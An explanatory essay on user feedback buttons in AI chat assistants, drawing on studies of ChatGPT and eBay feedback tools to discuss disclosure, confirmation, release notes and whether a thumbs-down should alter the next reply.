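Cooper and Zafiroglu focus more on what the buttons let users take part in than on individual clicks. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked the public to report harmful outputs and new risks, and ran a contest for free-form reports with $500 in credits for the winners. ChatGPT's feedback tools later moved towards thumbs, fixed categories and side-by-side choices. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this design encourages quick individual judgments about performance, discourages discussion among users, and leaves out people who are affected by ChatGPT but don't use it.

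In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives for writing a comment, with a weighted score of 32, compared with 159 for contributing to AI development. The researchers think the interface's design contributed to this pattern. The survey can't show that, because users may come across more factual errors than ethical problems.

The eBay study provides some support for their view. The feedback forms that Frik and colleagues examined all had categories for reply quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only some had categories for harm, bias or offensive content. Without the latter categories, users may not realize that the company wants to hear about such problems.

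Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to discuss the purposes of these systems with the public, including groups likely to be strongly affected. Unlike a thumbs-down, discussion lets people give reasons and change their minds. But it is slow, and they acknowledge that debating rules for a model's replies would still leave the company in charge of the main decisions.

### Saying what a click does

The simplest improvement is a short explanation next to the buttons, such as "Sends this chat to the company. It won't change the next reply. To correct the answer, type a message." The wording would have to match the product's data terms, which sometimes cover more than the current chat.

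Frik and colleagues found that products usually showed their privacy notice only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and sometimes after the vote had already been sent. The "Learn more" links mostly led to general policies that rarely explained what happens to feedback. The researchers recommend a short notice by the submit button, with a link to a page specifically about feedback.

Such a notice might not change much. The eBay users thought the one they tested was clear, but some admitted that they probably wouldn't read it in real life, and for most it changed neither how they felt about giving feedback nor their understanding of how eBay would use their data. An honest explanation could also lead people who had hoped for an immediate correction to click less often. The company would then collect less data, but those users would learn that they can get a better answer by typing.

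A product should also confirm that it has received the feedback. All 13 eBay users understood that a filled-in thumb meant their rating had been submitted. Most liked the short thank-you message, and several said it made them think eBay would take their feedback seriously. Frik and colleagues recommend telling users explicitly that their feedback is taken seriously. A company should say this only if it is true, because users can't tell from a thank-you message whether anyone reads the feedback.

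Participants who saw the mock-up said that a tool designed specifically for AI features made them more confident that eBay paid attention to users' opinions, although they had seen no evidence of what eBay did with the feedback. The study had no comparison group. eBay funded it, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript to protect confidential information, but the outside researchers ran the user tests themselves to limit bias.

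### Showing what changed

Companies could also tell users what their feedback has led to. For example, they could write in a release note that many users reported wrong leap-year answers and that the new version makes fewer of these errors in tests. This would be more credible than telling one person that their thumbs-down improved the model, since the company usually can't trace a change to a single click.

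Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people contributed more to online groups when they learned how their contributions were being used. In their own experiment, people who were told that the system was learning from them didn't trust it more, which suggests that telling people this isn't enough. A release note should therefore include something users can check, such as examples of questions that the old version got wrong.

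### Should a rating take effect at once?

A company could avoid much of the confusion by making the buttons do what some users already expect. If a thumbs-down changed the next reply, users would benefit from clicking it, and people who don't rate replies now might start. Users could also see whether the assistant had understood them. Research cited by Honeycutt and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can correct its errors.

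The main argument against this is that a thumbs-down doesn't always follow a mistake. Suppose the assistant revises its answer after every thumbs-down. Let p be the share of these clicks that follow a wrong answer, f the chance that the revision fixes a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain in correct answers per click is

pf − (1 − p)s.

With f = 60% and s = 50%, the revisions help if 70% of the clicks follow wrong answers (0.42 − 0.15 = +0.27) but do harm if only 40% of them do (0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06). The break-even point is p = s / (f + s), or about 45%. These figures are invented to illustrate that the result depends on how often users are right and how often the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Questions of tone or length are different because the user's preference is what counts.

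An immediate effect would also change what the ratings mean. People would start to use the thumbs-down as a second regenerate button, even for replies they had no complaint about. Others might avoid criticizing a bad reply for fear of disrupting a useful conversation. The company would then have more clicks but find them harder to interpret. Accidental clicks would also matter more, and users may not notice a way to undo them. Many of the eBay users overlooked the "Unsend" link until the researchers pointed it out.

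A compromise would be to leave the thumb as a message to the company and add a checkbox below the comment box labelled "Also send this comment to the assistant." If a user wrote that 1900 was not a leap year and ticked the box, the comment would appear in the chat as an ordinary message. The model would receive the reason along with the complaint, and the user could see what was added to the conversation.
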